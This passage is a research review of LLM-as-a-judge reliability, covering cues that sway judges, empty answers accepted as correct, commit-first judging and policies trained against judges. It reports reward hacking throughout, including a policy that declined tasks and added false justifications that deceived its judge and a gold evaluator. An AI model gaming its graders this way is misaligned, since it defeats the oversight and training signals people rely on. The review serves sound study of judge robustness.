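Safety is an exception. The 4B judge scored 95.3% and the 1.7B judge 84.5% when they didn't reason but had a written rubric describing a correct refusal. Both scored higher than when they reasoned without a rubric. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that a checklist helps more than open-ended thought because judging safety means applying a specific policy. They describe the rubric as better at every size, but in their own figures the 0.6B judge did worse with it (44.0%).

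Even with reasoning, the 0.6B judge scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability. The judge also failed to state its verdict in the required form for 7.0% of hard chat items and 4.3% of safety items, which may explain part of the shortfall. If these failures were counted as errors, its remaining verdicts were right about half the time.

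### How steady the verdicts were

Jayarao and colleagues then added irrelevant cues to 1,000 RewardBench pairs and measured how often the 4B judge's verdict stayed the same.

| Cue | Same verdict, no reasoning | Same verdict, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that most people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Label naming a well-known model or a human expert as the author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
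| Label giving the author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse response made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning helped on average with every cue. The one notable exception was on hard chat, where labels naming the author changed the reasoning judge's verdict slightly more often (consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%). That difference could easily be chance, since hard chat made up only a fraction of the 1,000 pairs.

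Length remained the most effective cue for misleading judges, even when they reasoned. It is also one of the easiest for a policy to exploit, because the policy only has to write longer answers.

### Consistency is not accuracy

Consistency measures whether a verdict stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer response will score 100% when the order of the responses is swapped, yet anyone can fool it by padding a response.

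The hard chat results show how much this matters. Let A be a judge's accuracy averaged over both orders and c its consistency when the order changes. If the verdict changes with the order, the judge is right once and wrong once. The share of pairs that it gets wrong in both orders is therefore

W = 1 − A − (1 − c)/2

Without reasoning, the 4B judge has an accuracy (A) of 0.601 and a consistency (c) of 0.728, so the share of pairs on which it reliably prefers the worse response (W) is about 26%. With reasoning, A is 0.788 and c is 0.800, so W is about 11%. Both W values are approximate because accuracy was measured on the full benchmark and consistency on the sample. Consistency rose by only 7 points, but W fell by more than half. The pairs counted in W matter most for exploitation because a policy can reliably exploit the error.

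Consistency can also overstate how well a judge resists cues. Jayarao and colleagues sampled the verdicts with some randomness, so a judge's verdict could change without any cue. A judge that picks the better response 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, will give the same verdict twice only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). At 95%, it will do so about 90% of the time. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning making verdicts less random, not less sensitive to cues. Asking about the same pair twice with no cue would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

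Accuracy under attack differs from consistency because it measures how often a judge still gives the right verdict when someone has added material to win a wrong one. A judge that keeps 95% of its verdicts when a cue is added can still be exploited, because an attacker who learns which 5% change will use the cue only in those cases. The cues in this experiment were also fixed sentences that nobody had tuned to the judge.

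### Text that imitates careful thought

Some cues may work because a judge reasons. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Qian Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that large reasoning models were notably more likely to prefer the second of two responses when a short phrase imitating a pause for thought appeared between them, as cited in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This may be because reasoning models often write such phrases just before correcting themselves, so they treat the first response as a discarded attempt.

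False evidence is a subtler problem. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then give their own estimate. One source, an analyst, either gave only a figure or also described a sensible method. When the analyst described a method, the message included valid statistics, impossible statistics or no statistics.

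In one impossible version, the analyst claimed to know the figure to within 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 accounts. The real margin would be nearly 2 points.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

S = (y − c)/(a − c)

where y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others. If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, then S is 27/33, or 0.82.

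When nobody else in the chat agreed with the analyst, adding impossible statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley tested four of their six models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3 32B) with reasoning on and off. They report that impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones (within 0.03) for every model in both modes. However, their baseline figures for another test show a gap of 0.08 for Sonnet with reasoning, so that model may have discounted the impossible statistics slightly.

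For three of the four models, reasoning did increase the extra influence of a described method with valid statistics over a bare figure. The difference rose from 0.11 to 0.24 for Qwen, 0.48 to 0.53 for Sonnet and 0.48 to 0.50 for Opus, but fell slightly for Haiku. This fits the prediction that reasons written into an output carry more weight with a judge that reasons. Trusting a documented estimate more than a bare one is sensible, but the models didn't check whether the reasons were sound.

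The models identified the impossible margin in 95% to 100% of reviews when Pradhan and Goley asked them to review the analyst's claim on its own. In the group chat, Sonnet questioned the margin only 29% of the time, and it still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. In one example, it called the margin suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight. A written objection therefore doesn't guarantee a different verdict, and a rationale may not mention the cue that swayed the judge. In the marketing scenario, though, the models rarely found the flaw even in isolation, so they seem to have lacked the knowledge to catch it.

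Technical language alone had little effect on most models. When the analyst described a method that didn't suit the task, most gave the description little more weight than a bare figure. OLMo 3.1 Think was a partial exception. When asked which source was most credible, it chose the analyst 78% of the time if the analyst described the unsuitable method and 9% of the time if the analyst gave only a figure.

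Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the kinds of flaw to look for. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for GPT-5.4, whose trust fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. For Qwen, however, the checklist increased trust in both.

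These models were weighing sources, not grading outputs. A judge that examines one response at a time more closely resembles the reviewer who saw the claim in isolation, and may catch more problems. But the reviewers also criticised every valid claim, so such a judge might reject good outputs too.

### Answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested a much cruder trick by giving judges candidate solutions that contained no answer. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were generic openings that announced a solution without giving one. The judges also saw the question and the correct reference answer, and had to say whether the candidate's final answer matched the reference. The researchers told general-purpose judges to reject anything unclear or incomplete, so every acceptance was a false positive.

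On average across ten such candidates and five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, 6.0%.

o1 had the lowest average of the general-purpose judges, but it was not reliably safe. It accepted 17.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 4.7% for Claude, and its worst single result was 37.3%. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

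Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a standard test of judges that compare solutions with reference answers. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was 89.1% accurate, yet it accepted only 12.6% of the empty candidates.

The test was a little unfair to Qwen2.5-72B because generic openings had already worked against it. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a policy they were training with that judge collapsed into writing little except such openings. But the Llama judges, which played no part in that training run, did even worse.

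Blocking a list of known phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to three of the openings that had worked. GPT-4o accepted one of these phrases as a correct answer to half of the school maths problems.

### When reasoning made it worse

Zhao and colleagues also asked four judges to reason step by step, sampled five replies and took the majority verdict. The table shows the share of empty candidates that each judge accepted.

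| Judge | All five sets, direct | All five sets, reasoning and voting | School maths, direct | School maths, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 96.7% |

Three of the four judges accepted fewer empty candidates overall, but the one that had been most robust became far worse. The experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning because it also introduced voting and a different sampling setting. Voting seems unlikely to explain such a large change, since it mostly reinforces the verdict a judge already tends to give.

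A possible cause is that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the candidate without checking whether it contains an answer. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, and they suggest that large judges may fail for the same reason. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty candidates.

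To test this idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge with nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the problem can't be the whole explanation. Judges also often need to see the question to evaluate open-ended answers, so removing it isn't always an option.

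The same idea could explain Qwen2.5-7B's results. Reasoning raised its acceptance rate by 75 points on school maths, by about 30 on MATH and by almost nothing on AIME, a set of olympiad-level problems. A judge of that size can solve most school problems if it writes out the steps, but few olympiad ones. Zhao and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and the pattern comes from one model. If the explanation is right, solving a task independently protects a judge only if it then compares its solution with the candidate answer.

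### How far retraining helped

Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by training on examples of it. They started with 160,000 graded solutions that another team had used to train a judge. They then had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these sentences as wrong. None of these sentences matched the phrases in the test.

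A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on all 180,000 examples accepted 0.1% of the empty candidates on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% on average.

The 20,000 fragments were only part of the reason. The other team had trained the same base model on the original 160,000 examples, and that judge already accepted only 1.1% on average, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. The fragments mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

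The retrained judges answer yes or no without any written reasoning, so a judge doesn't need to reason aloud to resist this trick. But the retraining covers a narrow kind of attack, and a complete, persuasive wrong answer is harder to reject than an empty one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking, might also mislead judges, but leave that for future work.

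### Recognising reward hacking

Some judges have to spot cheating rather than pick the better response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested Qwen3 235B as a detector of reward hacking, with and without reasoning. The detector rated how strongly each output from a small model showed reward hacking. Some of the outputs came from training runs that had taught the small model to cheat. No judge had supervised those runs, so this was a static test.

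In one task, the small model answered patients' medical questions and cheated by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. In the other, it wrote short biographies and cheated by inventing facts. The AUC in the table is the probability that the judge rates a random case of cheating above a random honest output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Reasoning | AUC | Cheating caught | Honest outputs flagged |
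|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (1,015 outputs) | Off | 0.694 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Medical questions (1,015 outputs) | On | 0.665 | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Biographies (93 outputs) | Off | 0.658 | 29.4% | 25.4% |
| Biographies (93 outputs) | On | 0.642 | 23.5% | 18.6% |

Reasoning made almost no difference to the medical results. On the biographies, it made the judge flag fewer outputs, but the sample was so small that this meant only two fewer cases of cheating caught and four fewer false alarms.

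The judge had no reference material in either task, neither the physician's answer nor the Wikipedia article that Wong and colleagues used to decide which claims were true. This may be why reasoning helped so little. The judge could spend longer assessing whether an invented date was plausible, but it could only check the date against what it had learned in training.

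## Can the answer being judged steer the judge's reasoning?

A judge usually reads the candidate answer before it writes anything, so its own reasoning can drift towards that answer, which is called anchoring. Wrong answers can steer judges, especially when they come with an argument. Making the judge write its own answer first prevents most false positives on school maths, but it helps much less when the judge can't solve the task or makes the same mistakes as the policy.

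### Adding the candidate's reasoning

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can choose whether to show it to the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) compared the two options in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked judges whether they were sure that a model's answer was correct, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

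In one test, Qwen3-8B judged the larger Qwen3-32B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Only 35.6% of the answers were right. The judge accepted 63.8% of them when given the answers alone and 93.6% when also given Qwen3-32B's reasoning. Adding the reasoning lowered the share of correct verdicts from 54.6% to 41.2%.

Stronger judges sometimes used the reasoning well. The table, calculated from Tu and colleagues' figures, shows the share of wrong answers to Natural Questions that each judge accepted.

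| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, alone | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, alone | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning led Claude to reject more of the wrong ones, but also 44% of the correct ones, up from 9%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning made all four judges much easier to fool. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong. A judge that can spot a weak model's bad arguments may therefore still be fooled by a model that writes more convincingly.

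Tu and colleagues also inserted four irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days." When the sentences were true and came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate as a judge fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. Making one of them false (an orbit of 100 days) lowered the rate only slightly further, to 58.8%. When the true sentences came at the end instead, the rate fell only to 86.0%.

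With true but irrelevant sentences at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek was now rejecting nearly all the correct ones. The judges seem to have reacted at least as much to how well the reasoning flowed as to whether it was true.

These judges wrote no reasoning of their own. The experiment shows that a candidate's argument can sway such judges, but it doesn't show whether a judge that reasons aloud would check the argument or simply repeat it.

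### Repeating the candidate's mistake

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) saw an early sign that judges can copy mistakes from the answers they grade. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they noticed that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately.

They then tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it two models' answers to each question in both orders. With the usual prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. When they told it to solve the problem before grading, with the answers still in view, it made that mistake in 6. When it solved the problem in a separate conversation and then saw its own solution as a reference, it made the mistake in 3.

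The difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be chance. GPT-4's written working is more informative. Zheng and colleagues found many cases in which GPT-4 made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading, even though it had been told to solve the problem independently.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

In July 2026, a researcher working alone published a much larger test, in which Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Training favoured the accepted answers over the rejected ones.

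The researcher checked the results on 1,319 other GSM8K questions by comparing each final answer with the answer key. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while the policy's accuracy stayed near 20%, so the policy had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

Accuracy was so low because the policy had to reply in a short fixed format with extended reasoning switched off. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason. The experiment therefore paired a weakened policy with a judge that could, at least in principle, catch its mistakes.

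The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 77% of them. The researcher then tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, counting an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and 65% on average over three runs.

If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the 55% would have been 47%. Training also created many of the shared mistakes. In 255 cases, all three judges accepted the policy's answer after training but had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer.

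Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a separate 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 56% to 85%. A panel is stricter than a single judge, but a policy can learn to produce answers that every member accepts if the same features of an answer make each of them more likely to accept it.

### The gap between the judge and the truth

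The damage can be measured by the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy. Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M its false-negative rate, meaning the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − M of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

P = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F

Subtracting A gives the gap:

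P − A = (1 − A)F − A × M

After self-play, P was 0.94 and A was about 0.20, so the gap was 0.74. The judge accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that F was about 0.93 and M about 0.01, and the formula gives

0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.74

The gap can never exceed 1 − A, the policy's error rate, which it would reach if the judge accepted everything. Here the limit was 0.80, and the gap reached most of it. If a policy is right 95% of the time, its judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 points. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks developers most want to improve.

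A small gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. If half of the answers are correct and the judge misjudges 20% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero. A policy trained against that judge could still learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

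### Recomputing and committing first

The researcher tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when unsure. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

The researcher then kept the candidate answer visible but required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two. The judge could accept the candidate only if the answers matched. With this commit-first rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answer was right 97% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge also improved greatly, accepting 3.5% of the wrong answers.

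*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a method similar to the rule with a word problem. Leo has 20 apples, gives half away, buys 12 more and bakes 5 in a pie. A candidate solution says that he has 11 left. An ordinary judge may follow the candidate's steps and find them plausible. A commit-first judge works out that he has 17 left and rejects the candidate because its answer doesn't match, however persuasive the steps are.

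Requiring a match also deals with a failure Zhao and colleagues found, in which a judge solved the problem correctly and then accepted a candidate that contained no answer.

Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had finished reasoning worked about as well. On all 1,319 questions, this "blind" judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. When the researcher used its verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The better reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

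A judge that solves every problem without seeing the policy's answer is in effect writing an answer key. This is useful when the policy is weaker than the judge, as it was here, but less useful for training a policy to solve problems that no available judge can solve.

### The limit on false positives

Independent solving puts a ceiling on how often a policy can fool the judge. Let c be a wrong candidate answer and s the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if s = c, and since c is wrong, s must then be wrong too. So for any wrong candidate,

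P(accept) = P(s = c) ≤ P(s is wrong)

If a judge solves 93% of problems without being influenced by the candidate answer, its own answer is wrong 7% of the time, so it can accept at most 7% of wrong candidate answers. The actual rate should be lower, because the judge must make the same mistake as the candidate. This would explain why the blind judge's rate was about 1%.

This calculation must use the judge's solving accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. If a judge solves 93% of all questions but only 60% of those the policy gets wrong, the ceiling is 40%, not 7%. Questions that are hard for the policy tend to be hard for the judge too, so the judge's average benchmark score will usually make the ceiling look too low.

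The limit also assumes that the judge works independently. A judge that can see the candidate answer can copy it, as GPT-4 did, and committing to an answer in writing then offers no protection.

### Did both judges have the same chance to reason?

The 71.9% and 1.2% rates come from a small sample. About 89 of the 128 answers were wrong, so the rates correspond to roughly 64 wrong answers accepted versus one. With so few cases, the true rate for commit-first judging could be as high as about 6%, but the difference is still far too large to be chance.

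A more serious problem is that the two judges may not have had the same opportunity to reason. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens and had to reply in a fixed format that puts scores for correctness and reasoning before an explanation. If it followed that order, it gave its verdict before writing any working, so telling it to recompute the answer would have achieved little.

The technical appendix gives no separate token limit for the commit-first judge in this test. A school maths problem can often fit into 256 tokens, so the lengths may have been similar. But the commit-first judge almost certainly had room to work out its answer before stating it. It got 97% of its own answers right, whereas the same model got only about 30% of these questions right as a policy, when it had to reply in a fixed format that listed the final answer first.

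The researcher claims that the judge's 71.9% acceptance rate for wrong answers proves anchoring, because a judge with 93% solving accuracy could accept at most 7% of them if it worked independently. But if the ordinary judge couldn't write any working first, its solving accuracy may have been closer to 30%. It could then accept up to about 70% of wrong answers while working independently, which is almost the same as the observed rate.

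The commit-first result counts against one version of the anchoring explanation. The judge could see the candidate answer while writing its own, yet it hardly ever copied a wrong one. On school maths, the main weakness may have been scoring without working through the problem, rather than reasoning biased by the candidate answer. If so, the experiment supports thinking before a verdict more than it supports committing to an answer.

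The token budgets were clearly unequal when the researcher repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Three of the five training runs showed reward hacking. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of those runs when it scored them directly, with at most 256 tokens. It accepted 1% or less when it solved the problems without seeing the answers, with reasoning switched on and up to 2,048 tokens.

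A test on code gave the judges much higher token limits. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, the judge picked the one it judged best, and hidden tests showed whether that program worked. An 8-billion-parameter judge overstated the success rate of its picks by 0.378, or by 0.227 when it first committed to its own solution. It had up to 24,576 tokens for that solution and 12,288 for judging, so commit-first judging still involved extra reasoning. The improvement was much smaller than on school maths, and the judge still overstated success considerably.

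None of these experiments clearly gave both judges the same opportunity to reason before the verdict, so the prediction that committing first protects a judge has still not been fairly tested.

### Weak judges and shared mistakes

Committing first did not help the smallest judge on code. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, its overstatement rose from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of its solutions were wrong, so the ceiling on false positives was too high to keep overstatement down. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the 0.588 figure (0.51 to 0.67), so this is better evidence that committing first doesn't help a weak judge than that it does harm.

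Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold with 11 judges. Each judge answered a question, then saw its own answer as a reference when grading another model's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other tasks. They also warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a correct answer, as the human experiments on defending a stated opinion would predict.

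A better policy is also harder to judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on 12 benchmarks. Judges caught the mistakes of weak solvers more easily than those of strong ones. They were also more likely to reject correct solutions to hard problems. A commit-first judge could be especially prone to this, because it rejects every correct answer it fails to reach itself.

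Independent solving gives little protection if the judge and the policy make the same mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. For a sample of wrong answers, they had the model answer the question again without seeing its first attempt. The new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases, and was correct in only about 8%.

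Hiding the candidate raised the false-positive rate on all five sets of questions, including from 68.2% to 94.8% on SLAKE. The new answer usually repeated the old mistake, and the model counted the match as confirmation. The ceiling still holds here, but it is 92% for a judge that solves only 8% of the relevant questions.

The models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. Using a different model as the judge should therefore help, but the self-play experiment shows that models from different companies can share mistakes, particularly after a policy has trained to exploit those mistakes.

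Jin and colleagues got better results by using the second answer to decide what to check. For example, if one answer places an abnormality in the left lung and the other places it in the right, the model turns this disagreement into a neutral question about the image. It answers that question without seeing either diagnosis, and only then decides which diagnosis the observation supports. This reduced the average false-positive rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative they tested. The judges were still poor overall, with an accuracy of 61.2% when right and wrong answers count equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

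### Essays and advice

Commit-first judging works on school maths because two correct solutions end in the same number. Two good essays on the same topic may share hardly a sentence, so a judge that accepted only essays that matched its own would reject all of them. If it instead accepted essays of similar quality, it would have to judge the candidate's quality, which is the original problem. Commit-first judging therefore doesn't limit false positives on essays as it does on maths.

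A judge could still write its own essay and use it as a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that weaker judges became substantially more accurate when they saw reference outputs from leading models, and that good human-written references could improve stronger judges too. But those references came from better writers than the judge. A judge's own essay adds no outside knowledge, and it could make the judge favour essays that resemble it.

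That bias would be hard to detect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that a more abstract summary of a text and a more descriptive one can both be defended. If a judge prefers the one that resembles its own writing, nobody can show that it has made a mistake, whereas they could if it preferred a wrong answer in maths.

The judge could instead commit to criteria before it sees any answer. The self-play researcher suggests this as future work, along with tests that a program can run. A judge prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) tells the model to work out maths answers itself, but to grade all advice on whether it is useful, specific and actionable. A judge that commits first would write new criteria for each question.

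For example, someone might ask whether to buy a flat or keep renting. Before reading the candidate's advice, the judge could write that a good answer must ask how long the person plans to stay, compare the full costs of both options and mention the risk of falling prices. The judge is then less likely to overlook that any of these points are missing if the candidate argues eloquently that rent is always wasted money.

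The judge must still decide whether the advice meets each criterion, and the candidate answer can influence that decision. A policy can also learn to mention each criterion without saying anything useful about it, as with any written list. This is harder when a criterion calls for a definite check. For example, the judge can test "the monthly costs add up to the stated total" by doing the sum itself, but it has to rely much more on its impression to assess "compares the full costs".

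## What happens when a model is trained to please a reasoning judge?

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained policies against a judge for up to 1,200 steps on tasks without an answer key, such as essays, and scored them with a gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against answer-only judges finished with poor gold scores, while those trained against the larger reasoning judges finished with excellent ones. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of the high-scoring policies, they found it had learned to deceive both its own judge and the gold evaluator.

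### How the experiment worked

The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They learned from gpt-oss-120b's grades for about 164,000 outputs. The reasoning judges also imitated its reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

where s is the gold evaluator's grade and ŝ is the judge's. Missing the grade by one point costs about 1% of the reward, and missing it by three costs 11%. Reasoning judges are more expensive to train and run, so the largest had 8 billion parameters.

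The policies were three existing chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen. The policy wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and training favoured those the judge scored above the group's average. At intervals, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the policy's outputs on 1,000 other prompts.

The reward was the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores, so the answer-only judges did not lose out by having their scores rounded.

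Liu and colleagues instructed the judges to check whether an output was designed to win a high score and to treat any such output as very poor. They added this instruction because policies had produced such outputs in preliminary experiments.

A static test of the judges did little to predict what would happen when models were trained against them. It measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 outputs, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A developer relying on this test would have picked the answer-only judge.

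### Training on answer-only judges

Most policies trained on answer-only judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge. Gold scores rose and then fell for all three policies and all four judge sizes, as in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later.

Liu and colleagues also tried a standard precaution, penalising the policy for straying too far from its original behaviour. They tested four penalty strengths with the largest judge, and the policy hacked the reward every time.

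*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar effect of judge size on school maths problems, where an answer key shows which answers are correct. The judges replied only yes or no. The table shows the results of training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against Qwen2.5 judges for 150 steps.

| Judge size | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
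| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

This policy barely improved even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the largest judge doesn't show that the judge was the cause. Factors other than the judge's size also mattered. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76% and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge accepted 89%.

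### Training on reasoning judges

Policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters also ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judge. But their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did not produce this result. Policies trained on it still declined, although they reached a higher peak and declined less severely than those trained on an answer-only judge of the same size.

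Liu and colleagues infer from the steep rise that the policies had found an effective way to earn high scores. Such discoveries typically start slowly because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. Suppose that one output in 10,000 initially uses a winning trick and that training doubles the odds of the trick every 50 steps. Only about 1% of outputs use it after 350 steps, but 62% do after 700 steps and 96% after 900.

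A policy seems to find a trick sooner when the trick also occurs in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias towards a feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. Exploitation began after 68 to 116 steps when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and after 460 to 478 steps when its odds of appearing in a good answer were about half those for a bad one. There were only six such runs, and steps aren't equivalent across experiments. Still, the pattern suggests that the policies in the gpt-oss experiment had found something that rarely occurs in good answers.

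### What the policy had learned

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently declined the task and added text that falsely presented the refusal to the judge as the correct response.

The paper prints one of gpt-oss-120b's judgments of such an output in full. In its written reasoning, the evaluator repeated the policy's false justification as fact and stated that the output contained nothing adversarial. It gave the output a 9. It was running at its highest reasoning effort and could have rejected the justification by comparing it with the user's request. This is a clear example of a reasoning judge adopting reasons supplied by the output, as the third prediction from the human evidence would suggest. But a single judgment can't show whether an answer-only evaluator would have resisted the same output.

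Liu and colleagues rewrote the evaluator's instructions several times, adding rules against this strategy, but it still failed to detect the deception. OpenAI had also trained the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, to resist instructions planted in the text it reads.

gpt-oss-120b may simply be a poor judge, but the better measurements suggest otherwise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), it judged whether answers to medical and science questions met specific criteria. It agreed with the majority of three frontier models 92% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5 did (93%). *RPRA* (2026), which used it to grade answers to maths and medical questions, among others, describes it as much less suitable than Llama 3.3 70B. It tended to give many responses the same grade, and some of its replies were corrupted, but these were impressions from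 running the experiment.

gpt-oss-120b seems to judge ordinary outputs well, but it failed on outputs from a policy trained for over a thousand steps against a close imitation of this judge.

### Deceiving a stronger judge

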